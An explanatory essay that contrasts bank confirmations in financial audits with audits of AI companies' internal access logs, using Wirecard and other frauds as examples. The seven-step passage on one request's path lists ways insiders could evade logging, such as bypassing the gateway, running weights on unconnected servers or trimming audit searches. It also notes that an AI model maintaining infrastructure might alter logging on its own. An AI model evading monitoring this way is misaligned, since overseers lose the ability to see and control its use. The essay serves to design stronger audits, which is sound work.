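# Why AI access audits lack the third-party confirmations that financial audits rely on

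## How financial auditors confirm a balance with an outside party

An audit is an examination of an organisation's records by someone independent of that organisation. An auditor can check a cash balance unusually well by writing to the bank, asking what the account held on a given day, and comparing the answer with the books of the company under audit (the auditee). This is external confirmation, meaning evidence that an auditor obtains directly from a party outside the auditee about a specific item in the auditee's records. Companies that build artificial intelligence keep access logs, which show who used or changed a model, when, and with what permission. Judging whether any outsider could confirm a line in such a log the way a bank confirms a balance requires knowing what a bank confirmation consists of and why it sometimes fails.

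### What an audit opinion claims

Management prepares a company's financial statements, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. In the United States, a regulator called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which sets out an auditor's general duties, an auditor who gives a clean opinion claims that the statements as a whole present the company fairly in all material respects, meaning any remaining error is too small to matter much to investors. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance" of this, which is high but not absolute. An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or leave the engagement.

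Financial statements contain many smaller claims, which auditors call assertions. Of the assertions in the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, existence and completeness matter most for confirmation. Existence is the claim that what the books record is real, for example that the $10 million in the ledger is in the bank. Completeness is the claim that the books leave out nothing they should contain, such as a loan the company took out. An auditor tests existence by starting from an entry in the books and looking for the item it records, but has to test completeness by starting outside the books and looking for the matching entry. A test that works well for one can be nearly useless for the other, which is why the PCAOB makes the relevance of evidence depend partly on whether the auditor designed the test to catch overstatement or understatement.

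The PCAOB also ranks evidence by reliability. As a general rule, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company ranks above evidence that comes only from inside it, evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents rank above copies. Someone in the finance department who invents a balance can probably also produce a ledger page, a reconciliation and an email thread to support it. Asking for ten more internal documents does not help, because under the PCAOB's standard more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Answers from the company's own staff are never sufficient by themselves.

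A bank statement that the company forwards to its auditor comes from an outside source, but the company had it first and could have edited it. The PCAOB recently tightened its rules for such documents when they are electronic. The auditor must understand where the company got them and how it handled them, and must test either whether the company changed them or the controls that would prevent a change. This requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

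### The steps of a confirmation

The US standard for confirmations is the PCAOB's *AS 2310*. The auditor first selects the items to confirm, and may not delegate this to the company, even to its internal auditors. For cash, the auditor need not select every account, but might include those with large balances or many transactions, those the company opened or closed during the year, and those that seem risky for other reasons.

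The auditor next chooses the confirming party, the person or organisation that will answer. The party has to know the information, and the auditor has to weigh anything that suggests bias or pressure. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023), in which the US securities regulator published the PCAOB's reasons for rewriting the standard, gives the example of management telling the auditor not to write to a certain supplier because it never replies. Management may be right, or it may have understated what the company owes that supplier and want to keep the auditor from finding out. The auditor also checks the address, since the company usually provides it. Some auditors compare it with the one on the confirming party's website.

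A confirmation request can be positive or negative. A positive request asks for a reply in every case. It either states the balance and asks whether the recipient agrees, or leaves the balance blank for the recipient to fill in. Blank forms tend to give better evidence, because a recipient can agree to a printed figure without checking it, but they take more effort and so bring fewer replies. A negative request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. The auditor then treats silence as agreement, although the recipient may just as easily have thrown the letter away.

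The auditor sends the request directly to the outside party, such as a bank, and receives the answer directly. AS 2310 lists warning signs that somebody has intercepted or altered the exchange, such as a reply that comes from a different address, carries no signature, or includes no trace of the original request. If the bank sends its answer to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to send it again. An answer given only by telephone does not count as a response. Many US banks now reply only through an electronic intermediary that connects banks and audit firms. The auditor then has to examine the intermediary's controls and assess whether the company could override them, for example through ownership or a business relationship.

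When a reply differs from the company's books, auditors call the difference an exception. They must evaluate whether the exceptions, singly or together, point to a misstatement, a weakness in the company's controls, or both. The SEC notice gives an example in which the company's books show an unpaid invoice of $20,000, but the customer confirms only $18,000. The customer had overpaid a different invoice and applied the extra $2,000 to this one, while the company applied it elsewhere. Nobody has misstated anything, but the auditor should confirm that by looking at purchase orders and payments that came from the customer, not just at the company's explanation.

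Often the outside party doesn't reply. The auditor then follows up and, if that fails, uses alternative procedures. For a bank account, this can mean viewing the balance on the bank's own secure website. For a customer's debt, the auditor can check whether the customer later paid, or inspect shipping documents and signed contracts. The auditor must also reconsider the risk of fraud in light of the failed request. The auditor may skip the alternative procedures for items too small to affect the result, even when combined with other errors, but must then count those items as entirely false when adding up the possible errors.

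### The 2023 revision

The previous standard on confirmations dated from 1991, and the PCAOB took it over in 2003 with few changes. It included a presumption that auditors would confirm what customers owed but no requirement to confirm cash, though many large firms did so as a matter of policy. The PCAOB adopted the new standard, AS 2310, on 28 September 2023, and the SEC approved it on 1 December 2023. It applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so companies whose books close in December first came under it with their 2025 audits.

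The revised rule now covers cash held by third parties whenever it is a significant account. The auditor must either confirm the cash or directly access information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains, for example by using read-only credentials that the bank itself provides. The PCAOB regards such access as at least as persuasive as a written reply, since the auditor sees the bank's record first-hand. For customer debts, but not for cash, the auditor may instead rely on outside documents that the company received if experience shows that customers do not reply, though never on the company's internal records alone. Under the revision, negative requests can only supplement other tests because they do not provide enough evidence by themselves.

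The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the auditors of US public companies, objected that the draft put too much weight on confirmation compared with other kinds of evidence. It added that response rates were falling and that frauds are much harder to detect when the third party colludes with the auditee. In response, the board dropped a sentence that had called confirmation generally more persuasive than other procedures where there is a risk of fraud, and it added the option of direct access. It kept the presumption that auditors get evidence about cash from an outside source. The board seems to have been right to keep it, because collusion weakens documents that reach the auditor through the company at least as much as it weakens a confirmation.

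US audits of private companies and non-profits are moving the same way, although more slowly. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the standards for these audits, announced a similar requirement for cash in May 2026 (AICPA, 2026). The requirement takes effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, according to Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Standard on External Confirmations* (2026).

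### A worked example

Suppose a company's ledger shows $10.0 million in a bank account on 31 December. The auditor selects this account, finds the bank's confirmation department without the company's help, and sends the department a form with the balance left blank. The bank replies that the account held $9.4 million on that date. Auditors call the $0.6 million difference, which is 6% of the recorded balance, an exception.

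The company's treasurer says the $0.6 million is a deposit in transit. A customer's payment went to the bank on the last afternoon of the year, the company recorded it the same day, and the bank credited it after the holiday. Such delays are common, but a treasurer could give the same explanation for money that does not exist, so the auditor gets the statement for the following weeks directly from the bank.

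If the statement shows a credit of $0.6 million on 2 January, and the payer is the customer whom the treasurer named, the two records agree after all:

$9.4m (bank, 31 December) + $0.6m (deposit in transit) = $10.0m (ledger, 31 December)

The payer's identity matters because if the $0.6 million had come from another of the company's own accounts, and the company had still counted it there on 31 December, the year-end total would include the same money twice. Even an innocent delay should be examined, because the PCAOB wants auditors to consider whether timing differences point to a weakness in the company's controls.

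Suppose instead that January and February pass and no such deposit arrives. The ledger then overstated cash by $0.6 million, and the auditor has to ask who made the entry, whether other deposits in transit have the same problem, and whether the error is large enough to change the audit opinion. The bank only reported a number from its own books, without looking for fraud, but the difference between that number and the company's gave the auditor something specific to investigate.

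### Six conditions for a confirmation to work

AS 2310 contains no list of conditions for success, but its requirements make little sense unless certain things are true of the party that answers and of the way the auditor reaches it. There appear to be six:

1. The outside party keeps its own books. A bank tracks deposits because it owes the money to its customers, and it would do so whether or not the auditee kept a ledger. A party that merely stores a copy of the auditee's figures can only repeat them.
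2. The party knows the fact in question. Banks know balances. A custodian may know how many shares it holds for a company without knowing what they are worth, and a customer can confirm a debt that it has no intention of paying, so confirmations say little about value.
3. The party is independent of the auditee. A supplier that depends on the auditee for most of its sales may sign whatever the auditee puts in front of it.
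4. The party is allowed and willing to answer. Several commenters told the PCAOB that third parties have no legal duty to reply. Some large retailers and defence contractors refuse as a matter of policy, and many bank customers now ignore unexpected letters about their accounts for fear of fraud.
5. The auditor controls the channel, from the address on the request to the arrival of the reply.
6. The request concerns a discrete item, such as a balance on a date, an invoice or a term in a contract. No bank could look up an answer to the question whether a company had managed its money properly all year.

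Ordinary bank accounts meet all six so routinely that the conditions are easy to overlook. They become visible when one of them fails.

### Three frauds

Confirmation became compulsory in the United States because of a scandal that broke in 1938 at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company. The company had reported fraudulent inventories and customer debts, and according to the SEC notice, its auditors missed this because their procedures did not include confirmation. In 1939 the accounting profession responded by requiring auditors, with some exceptions, to communicate directly with customers about what they owe. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors who had not done so also had to disclose this in the audit report.

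*If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Parmalat, the Italian dairy company that collapsed in 2003, directed its auditors, Grant Thornton, to send a confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of the company's lawyers. An Italian court later convicted the lawyer for his role in the fraud. The account comes from Brian Fox, a former accountant who founded a company that runs an electronic confirmation network, so he has a commercial interest in telling it. But he also says that he never checked an address when he was an auditor, and that nobody told him to. Kahn credits the same network with exposing a $215 million fraud at Peregrine Financial Group, an American commodities broker, which suggests that a channel outside the auditee's control can help expose fraud.

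Wirecard is the most instructive of the three because more than one condition failed and the auditors came close to the truth early on. The German payments company claimed to keep large sums in Asia in escrow accounts, in which a trustee holds money on someone else's behalf. The trustee was a Singapore firm, Citadelle Corporate Services, and the bank was supposedly Singapore's OCBC. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, audited Wirecard for about a decade and gave its accounts clean opinions. *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, a June 2020 Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, cites people with first-hand knowledge of the audits. They said that between 2016 and 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of checking with OCBC. OCBC declined to comment. A person briefed on the details said that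 Wirecard had no relationship with OCBC, that the trustee had no escrow account there, and that OCBC had received no query from EY about Wirecard in those years.

Wirecard later told its auditors that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. KPMG, which carried out a special audit, could not obtain original bank documents proving that the deposits existed. In June 2020, the two banks told EY that the paperwork was fake. Wirecard disclosed that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

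The trustee had told EY as much four years earlier, according to a later Financial Times report in The Irish Times that draws on documents and testimony from the criminal trial in Munich. EY wrote to Citadelle in February and March 2016 about balances at the end of 2015, when Wirecard's accounts showed about €150 million in escrow. A director of Citadelle answered in writing that the firm held no money for Wirecard or any of its subsidiaries. EY then asked Wirecard to clear up the discrepancy. Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the trustee had meant "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow, which it did the same day. The executive who became the chief witness at the trial said that in later years he forged bank statements and balance confirmations himself and passed them to Citadelle, which sent them on to EY. Singapore police charged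 the Citadelle director with 14 counts of falsifying documents.

At least three of the six conditions held for OCBC. A bank balance is a discrete item, and the bank kept its own books and would have known at once that there was no such account. The problem was that EY relied on the trustee, Citadelle, instead of the bank. Citadelle's answers were not based on an independent record of money received, since there was no money, and according to the evidence from Munich it was working with Wirecard by the end. EY also lost control of how the confirmations were delivered. Some of the documents came through Wirecard, and Wirecard forged others under the trustee's name. Hansrudi Lenz, an accounting professor consulted by the Financial Times, said that third-party confirmations were not sufficient and that the auditor needs full control over their delivery. The worst failure may have been in March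 2016, when a confirmation request got a true answer and EY asked Wirecard, the company it was auditing, to explain the exception.

In its defense, EY has called the affair an elaborate fraud by many parties in several countries, of a kind that even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover. It has also said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on information from the trustee. If that is right, OCBC could not have answered a letter from the auditor. But if no letter reached OCBC between 2016 and 2018, nobody tested this in those years. Even if the law did bar OCBC from answering, the trustee's word would have been no better as evidence. AS 2310 did not apply to Wirecard, whose shares were not registered in the United States, but its approach seems sound. When no suitable party can answer, the auditor looks for other reliable evidence and reconsiders the risk of fraud.

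APAS (2023), the body that oversees auditors in Germany, found breaches of professional duty in EY's Wirecard audits of 2016 to 2018 and took action against the firm and five individual auditors. Seven others gave up their licences, which ended the proceedings against them. The Independent reported that EY's German arm was fined €500,000 and banned for two years from auditing certain kinds of companies, with a right of appeal. The Irish Times reported in *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) that EY had said it "deeply regrets" not finding the fraud sooner.

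### Accounts that nobody asked about

All three companies recorded assets that did not exist. Confirmation suits that problem well because the auditor can see from the false entry which party to ask. Missing entries are harder to find this way because the auditor usually selects items from a list the auditee produced, such as a schedule of bank accounts or a register of suppliers. Confirmations do not test whether such lists are accurate and complete. PCAOB standards require the auditor to test that separately, or to test the controls over the lists.

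Confirmations can help, to a limited extent, to find items missing from a company's records. AS 2310 lists completeness among the claims that a confirmation can support, with debts and unpaid bills as examples. An auditor who writes to a bank about a deposit should also consider asking about loans, credit lines and guarantees, since the reply may include a loan that the company left out. A letter to a supplier may reveal an unrecorded invoice. Both methods work only if the auditor already knows that the company deals with the bank or supplier.

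The auditor doesn't send a request to a second bank if it isn't on the company's list. The auditor might still discover it by chance, for example if a statement from the first bank shows a transfer to an unfamiliar account. But if the hidden account's money came from elsewhere, there is no such transfer, and every reply the auditor receives can match the ledger exactly while the account stays off the books.

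## What AI access logs record and why most entries have no counterparty

An AI company's access log can be accurate but incomplete, omitting the use of a model that an auditor most needed to see. How much the omission matters depends on what someone could do with a powerful model in private.

### Why access needs an audit

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and in April 2025 they considered such systems far beyond what existed. One danger they describe is exclusive access. AI companies will probably restrict their most dangerous capabilities, even among their own employees, but the restrictions may not bind the chief executive.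 An executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, citing respectable reasons such as productivity or legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse.

Even without the risk of a coup, there are reasons to audit access. An employee might misuse a model, steal it or tamper with it because of a grievance, an ideology or a foreign government's money. Companies also have their most capable models to themselves for a while. The AI company Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues to the reports that companies should give regulators. The guide also quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of the company's security standard because defending against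 them would take more than the company had so far achieved.

Forethought recommends that AI companies systematically log internal use and review the logs afterwards alongside each user's role and duties, because a request to find flaws in software is routine for a security engineer but odd for someone in sales. The review has to cover patterns over time, since some misuse looks harmless in any single session. For models without safeguards, Forethought suggests that companies allow access only through interfaces that log and monitor use, require permission from several people, or avoid training such models at all.

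Forethought wants outsiders to know who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. It says that for high-stakes uses such as AI research, companies should give this information to trusted outside parties and publish a redacted version. If a company does not share a powerful capability, several trusted parties should at least be able to monitor its use, with access to saved logs and transcripts. Independent auditors should have enough access to verify that the information is accurate and the redactions are appropriate. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, so an access audit has to account for misuse by someone who outranks the people who run the log.

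It is unclear how much of their internal AI use companies log. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a former OpenAI employee reviewed what the companies had published and worried that most internal use went unmonitored. Public silence is weak evidence of this, since a company may monitor its staff without announcing it. At a minimum, the post asks companies to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. The post is mainly about AI systems that misbehave on their own, but the same logs would also help detect people who misuse them.

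### What an entry contains

An entry useful to an auditor would have at least the following fields. The example is invented.

| Field | Example | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Employee 4471, research team | Compare the request with the person's duties |
| Model version | Unreleased model, build 12 | See whether the public had anything as capable |
| Safeguards | Off | See whether the model would have refused dangerous requests |
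| Time | 14 March, 22:41 | Match the entry with logins and other records |
| Request and response | Full text | Judge what the person wanted and got |
| Approval | Request 883, team leader | Check that someone with authority agreed |

An access log would need to cover more than questions and answers. Maheshwari and colleagues distinguish between permission to query a model, permission to fine-tune it (train it further) and access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and technical staff often fine-tune models during ordinary research. Their guide asks companies to tell regulators roughly how many people have each kind of access, how many can use versions with reduced safety filters, and whether the company logs all interactions.

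The user field can also fail to identify the person behind a request. An employee may give one instruction to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, and the agent may then send thousands of requests under its own account. Those entries help an auditor only if they can be traced to the employee who gave the instruction.

### One request, from login to stored record

Suppose a researcher asks an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, to look for weaknesses in a piece of software. Companies' systems differ, but such a request would typically go through the following steps. At each step, the company's own administrators could make the record false or incomplete.

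1. The researcher logs in. The company's identity system checks who she is and issues a temporary credential. An administrator could create an account under an invented name, or let someone borrow an account that belongs to an automated program, so that the log shows the wrong user.
2. An access system looks up whether she may use this model without safeguards. An administrator could add somebody to the permitted group for an hour, or enter an approval that nobody gave.
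3. The request reaches a gateway, a program that stands in front of the model, numbers each request and copies it for the log. An administrator could exempt certain users from the copying, or open another route to the model that bypasses the gateway.
4. The model server, which holds the weights, computes the answer. An administrator could load the weights onto another server with no connection to the log, or label an unreleased model with the name of a public one.
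5. The gateway and the server send their records to a collection system. An administrator could add a filter that drops some of them. Records also get lost here by accident, for example when a machine crashes, so a gap does not prove that anyone cheated.
6. A database stores the record. An administrator could edit or delete it, or shorten the period for which the company keeps records and let routine deletion do the rest.
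7. The auditor asks for the log, and an employee runs a search and hands over the results. That employee could leave entries out of the search without touching the database.

Tampering with the database is the most obvious of these methods, but bypassing the gateway to run a request on an unconnected server is perhaps more worrying. A backup or another system may still hold a copy of a record that someone edited or deleted, whereas a request that bypassed the gateway may never have been recorded.

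A company can make all this harder by giving different administrators charge of different systems. One rogue engineer then can't do everything alone, and comparing the systems can reveal discrepancies that need explaining, such as an hour when a model server was busy but the gateway recorded no requests. This protects less well against an executive who can instruct or replace every administrator involved, and it may also weaken as AI takes over the administrators' work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists maintaining core development and deployment infrastructure among the privileged tasks for internal models. A model with that job might be able to change the logging, on someone's orders or on its own.

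### Five kinds of access event

The table shows whether five events that an access log might record meet the six conditions for a confirmation to work. A dash means that the condition cannot apply because there is no outside party.

| | Customer's direct call to a model | Customer's call through a cloud reseller | Employee's query to an internal model | Reading or copying of weights | Change to permissions or logging |
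|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could answer | The customer | The reseller or the customer | Nobody outside | Nobody outside | Nobody outside |
| Keeps its own books | Often | Yes, for billing | – | – | – |
| Knows the fact | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
| Independent | Usually | Depends on its ties to the AI company | – | – | – |
| Allowed and willing to answer | Uncertain | Uncertain | – | – | – |
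| Auditor can control the channel | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Discrete item | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Direct calls to a model are the log entries most like a bank balance, because an outside party can often confirm them. A software firm that sends requests to a model over the internet often keeps a record of them, if only to check its bill, so an auditor could ask how many it made on 3 May. But the firm knows only what it sent and received, so it can't tell whether the reply came from the model version named on it, or whether someone at the AI company read the exchange afterwards. Individual chatbot users would be less useful to an auditor, since few keep records and many would take the auditor's message for a scam. When a customer buys access through a cloud company, the cloud company also has billing records, but its business ties to the AI company may compromise its independence.

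An employee's query starts on a company laptop, crosses the company's network, runs on a company server and is stored in a company database. The employee doesn't pay for it, so no customer gets a bill they'd have reason to check.

Reading model weights may leave even less evidence, because reading a file does not change it. Forethought suggests that companies take a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training and store it in several safe places. This would reveal that someone had altered the weights but not that someone had copied them. If a thief sends the copy to someone outside the company, the recipient knows about it but is an accomplice, no more likely to tell the auditor the truth than Wirecard's trustee was in the later years of that fraud.

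Changes to permissions or logging are also internal, and they affect what the rest of the log contains. If an administrator turns off logging for one user and the log omits that change, the auditor has no reason to look for the user's missing requests.

All three internal events are discrete items, so the auditor could ask about each one specifically, such as whether employee 4471 queried build 12 at 22:41. But nobody outside the company has a separate record against which to check the answer.

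Outsiders do sometimes see part of these events. Some AI companies rent their machines from cloud providers, which may keep their own records, and a company may buy its login system or log storage from a software vendor. A login vendor could confirm that the researcher signed in at 22:38, but not what she then asked the model. A storage vendor has only what the company sends it, so it can't confirm that the company sent everything.

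The auditor could also write to the employee named in an entry, although the reply would not be an external confirmation. If an executive had borrowed a researcher's account, the researcher might reply that she was on holiday that week. But writing to her would not help if she were the one misusing the model.

Outsiders can therefore best confirm the use of models the company already sells them. The exclusive use that worries Forethought would be in the internal entries, if the log recorded it at all.

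### Why checking the entries does not find the missing ones

Bank confirmations are good at catching false entries that a company adds to its books to look richer. Someone who misuses a model usually wants to keep the misuse out of the log, so an access audit must above all test whether the log is complete. Confirming recorded entries is a poor way to test that.

*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, warns that confirming the customer debts recorded in a company's books cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. It gives this as an example of choosing the wrong procedure rather than drawing an unlucky sample.

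Suppose a log has 1,000,000 entries, of which 40 are false, and the auditor can recognise a false entry on checking it. The chance that a random sample of 500 includes at least one false entry is about:

1 − (1 − 500/1,000,000)^40 ≈ 2%

With a sample of 50,000, the chance rises to about 87%, and an auditor who checks every entry finds all 40. Now suppose that all 1,000,000 entries are true, but administrators have kept another 40 requests out of the log. The chance of finding one of those is zero for any sample size, even if the auditor checks the whole log. Auditors normally project the errors in a sample onto the whole population, so here they would find no errors and project none.

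To test for omitted items, the PCAOB has auditors select from a source that includes them. An auditor who suspects that a company has left out debts to suppliers can sample payments made after the end of the year and check whether any were for earlier purchases. One who suspects unrecorded sales can start from shipping documents. These tests work because the missing item eventually shows up somewhere else. An unrecorded debt tends to turn into a payment because the supplier wants its money, but an unlogged query creates no such claim on the company.

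Tests of existence and accuracy still have some use in an access audit. Someone misusing the system may prefer a misleading entry to a missing one, such as an entry with a colleague's name or a harmless stated purpose. And if the auditor compares the log with the total work the company's machines did, an insider might invent ordinary-looking requests to account for the machine time a secret project used.

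### How financial auditors manage without a counterparty

Financial audits also cover items that no outsider can confirm. A company keeps stock in its own warehouse, calculates its own payroll, and makes internal journal entries, such as those for the yearly depreciation of its machines. The PCAOB's alternative procedures cover such items too. Auditors give clean opinions on companies with full warehouses every year, so the lack of a counterparty can't by itself make an access audit impossible. The remaining question is whether the alternative procedures also work for access logs.

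Auditors attend a company's stock count, where they watch the staff and recount some items themselves. They trace items from the stock list to the shelves to test existence, and from the shelves to the list to test completeness. An auditor could do something similar in a data centre by picking a server and asking which log receives its records. The auditor could also take the current list of people who can read the weights and look for each person's approval.

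An auditor can count servers and permissions on the day of the visit, but a query is over in seconds or minutes. Weights persist, but nobody can be sure of having counted every copy. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a single ordinary drive. Someone who copies weights also leaves the original in place, so there is no shortage like the one that stolen goods leave in a warehouse.

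The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* directs auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable, for example by varying the timing or arriving unannounced. This also works well in access audits, because an administrator who doesn't know when the auditor will look can't arrange to shut down an unlogged server beforehand. Unpredictability is less effective at catching brief events. If someone holds a forbidden permission for one hour in a year, twelve snapshots at random moments have only about a 12 in 8,760 (0.14%) chance of catching it. More frequent snapshots would improve the odds, but they would probably have to run automatically on the company's systems, which again raises the question of who controls those systems.

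Payroll has more outside evidence than the objection suggests. Auditors can compare the list of employees with contracts and trace wages to bank records, and unpaid employees will complain. Auditors can also estimate the total. If a company has 500 employees who earn $6,000 a month on average, its monthly payroll should be about $3 million, so auditors would need an explanation if the ledger showed $3.4 million.

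The headcounts that Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to report would allow a rough equivalent. If a company says that 60 people can use a model with reduced safety filters and the log shows 63 users, the auditor can ask about the discrepancy. Estimating the expected number of requests is much less useful. One researcher may send ten requests in a day and another, using agents, ten thousand, so an auditor would not notice if a few dozen were missing.

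Auditors search the ledger for unusual journal entries, such as those that a senior manager made late at night without supporting documents. They could search an access log in the same way, and Forethought's proposal to compare use with duties is similar. But the ledger has an arithmetic check that the log lacks. The opening balance plus the year's entries must equal the closing balance, which the auditor can compare with the bank's figure or the stock in the warehouse. If someone deletes an entry, the totals no longer match.

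An access log has no closing balance to check its entries against. Numbering the requests helps a little, since a jump from 5,017 to 5,019 shows that an entry is missing, but a request that bypassed the gateway never got a number. The closest equivalent to a closing balance is the total computing that the company's machines did, if the auditor can establish it independently.

An auditor of AI access can also do something similar to the search for later payments, by looking for the products of a model's work. The auditor could pick a piece of code that a model wrote and look in the log for the session that produced it. If there is no such session, the log is incomplete. This seems to be one of the better tests available inside the company, because it starts outside the log. But it finds only uses that left a product where the auditor can see it. An executive who asks a model for a political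 strategy and reads the answer off the screen leaves no such product. The auditor can also have an employee send a few requests and check that they appear in the log, though this shows only that logging works for requests sent the normal way.

For routine access, the alternatives could help an auditor check things such as whether most servers are connected to the log and whether the people using a model have permission. They are much less useful against a capable insider who wants to hide one event. Financial auditors can accept some undetected errors because they set a tolerable misstatement, the largest error in an account that would not make the statements as a whole materially wrong. A company with a few unrecorded invoices may still have presented its finances fairly. But an access log missing only one entry in a million could still omit the copying of the model's weights.

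## What audits of AI companies rest on today

An auditor of an AI company has few outsiders to ask, so they have to work mostly with records that the company itself produces. Some safeguards make these records harder to fake, but they are much more effective against carelessness than against deceit.

### Testing records that the auditee produces

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether everyone who could read the weights of an unreleased model last year had permission to do so. The company emails a spreadsheet of 400 accounts. The auditor should confirm that the list is complete before checking the accounts, because someone may have deleted a few rows.

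The auditor watches an employee extract the list of accounts, in person or over a shared screen, and notes which system the employee searches, the exact search terms, the time and the number of results. The search terms matter because a search can look complete while leaving out closed accounts or administrator accounts. If the search returns 403 accounts and the file that arrives has 400, someone has to explain the missing three. Watching the extraction catches an employee who trims the results, but it doesn't reveal whether someone deleted an account from the system the week before.

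The auditor then tests whether the list is complete by comparing it with a second system. The 403 accounts might come from the system where managers approve access, but the settings of the storage system that holds the weights determine who can open the files. If those settings list 407 accounts, the extra four may belong to backup programs or to people an administrator added without approval.

The auditor also traces samples in both directions between the approvals and the storage settings. The auditor checks that each person in a sample of approvals received only the access a manager had agreed to, then takes a sample of accounts from the storage settings and looks for the approval behind each one. The second check matters more here because it can reveal access that nobody approved. A list of people who left the company is also useful, because their access should have ended when they left.

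As with logging, having separate teams run the two systems protects less well against an executive who can give orders to both teams. Comparing the two lists also won't reveal a copy of the weights that someone has put on a server neither system covers.

Interviews can help with that last problem. Auditors ask several people separately how access works in practice, who can override the rules, and what happens when someone needs access urgently. Their answers are weak evidence by themselves, but an engineer may mention a second cluster of machines that the documents omit, which the auditor can then look for.

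Auditors who interview a company's staff will learn less if the staff are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

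### What a SOC 2 report vouches for

Companies that sell online services often answer their customers' security questions with a SOC 2 report, a type of report created by the AICPA. The company's management describes a system and its controls, meaning the rules and mechanisms that should keep it secure, and an independent accounting firm tests the controls against the AICPA's criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists each control with the auditor's test and its result.

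A typical control is that a manager must approve access before an administrator grants it. The auditor obtains the list of the year's grants, tests whether it is complete, picks a sample, and looks for the approvals. Suppose there were 400 grants and the auditor checks 25 at random. If 20 of the 400 lacked an approval, the sample has about a 73% chance of including at least one of them. If only one lacked an approval, the chance is 25/400, or about 6%. Such tests can show whether a company usually follows its own rules, but they will probably miss a single exception made for someone powerful.

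A clean Type 2 report gives a customer reasonable assurance that the controls in the description existed and generally worked during the period. That assurance is useful because a company that never removes the accounts of former employees, or lets anyone read the weights, would struggle to get a clean report. But the accounting firm does not vouch for individual log entries or claim that the log contains every use of every model. Nor does it give an opinion on whether the uses were proper, so an executive with a valid approval could use a model to plan a coup without causing an exception in the report.

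The report also covers only the system that management described. An AI company might obtain a report for the service it sells to businesses and leave out the machines on which its researchers use unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this problem, in which a company protects its public interface well but leaves its training systems or stored weights comparatively exposed. An auditor who examines only the interface can then overestimate the company's overall security.

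Audits often leave out suppliers as well. If a company rents its machines from a cloud provider, its SOC 2 report may exclude the provider's controls and leave readers to consult the provider's own report. That report comes from an outside party, but it describes how the provider generally runs its service, so readers can't use it to confirm what a particular customer did at a particular time.

The nearest international equivalent is certification to ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. A certification body examines how the company identifies and handles its security risks, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and does shorter checks during that period. The company again defines the scope. Outsiders usually see less detail than in a Type 2 report, since a certificate doesn't list the result of each test.

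### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that go well beyond security controls. They want outside experts to use extensive access to non-public information to verify the safety and security claims of companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. They define four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can trust a given audit.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
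|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Main evidence | Tests of several model versions, written company statements, a few internal documents | Partial access to systems' inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, compute records, safety documents, interviews across the company | Full access to all models, detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin, continuous monitoring | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections, several independent teams |
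| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documentation | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and uses of models |
| Cannot detect | Intentional concealment, undisclosed systems | Long-running concealment, shadow systems, sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion among several parties | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
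| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Ready | Now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

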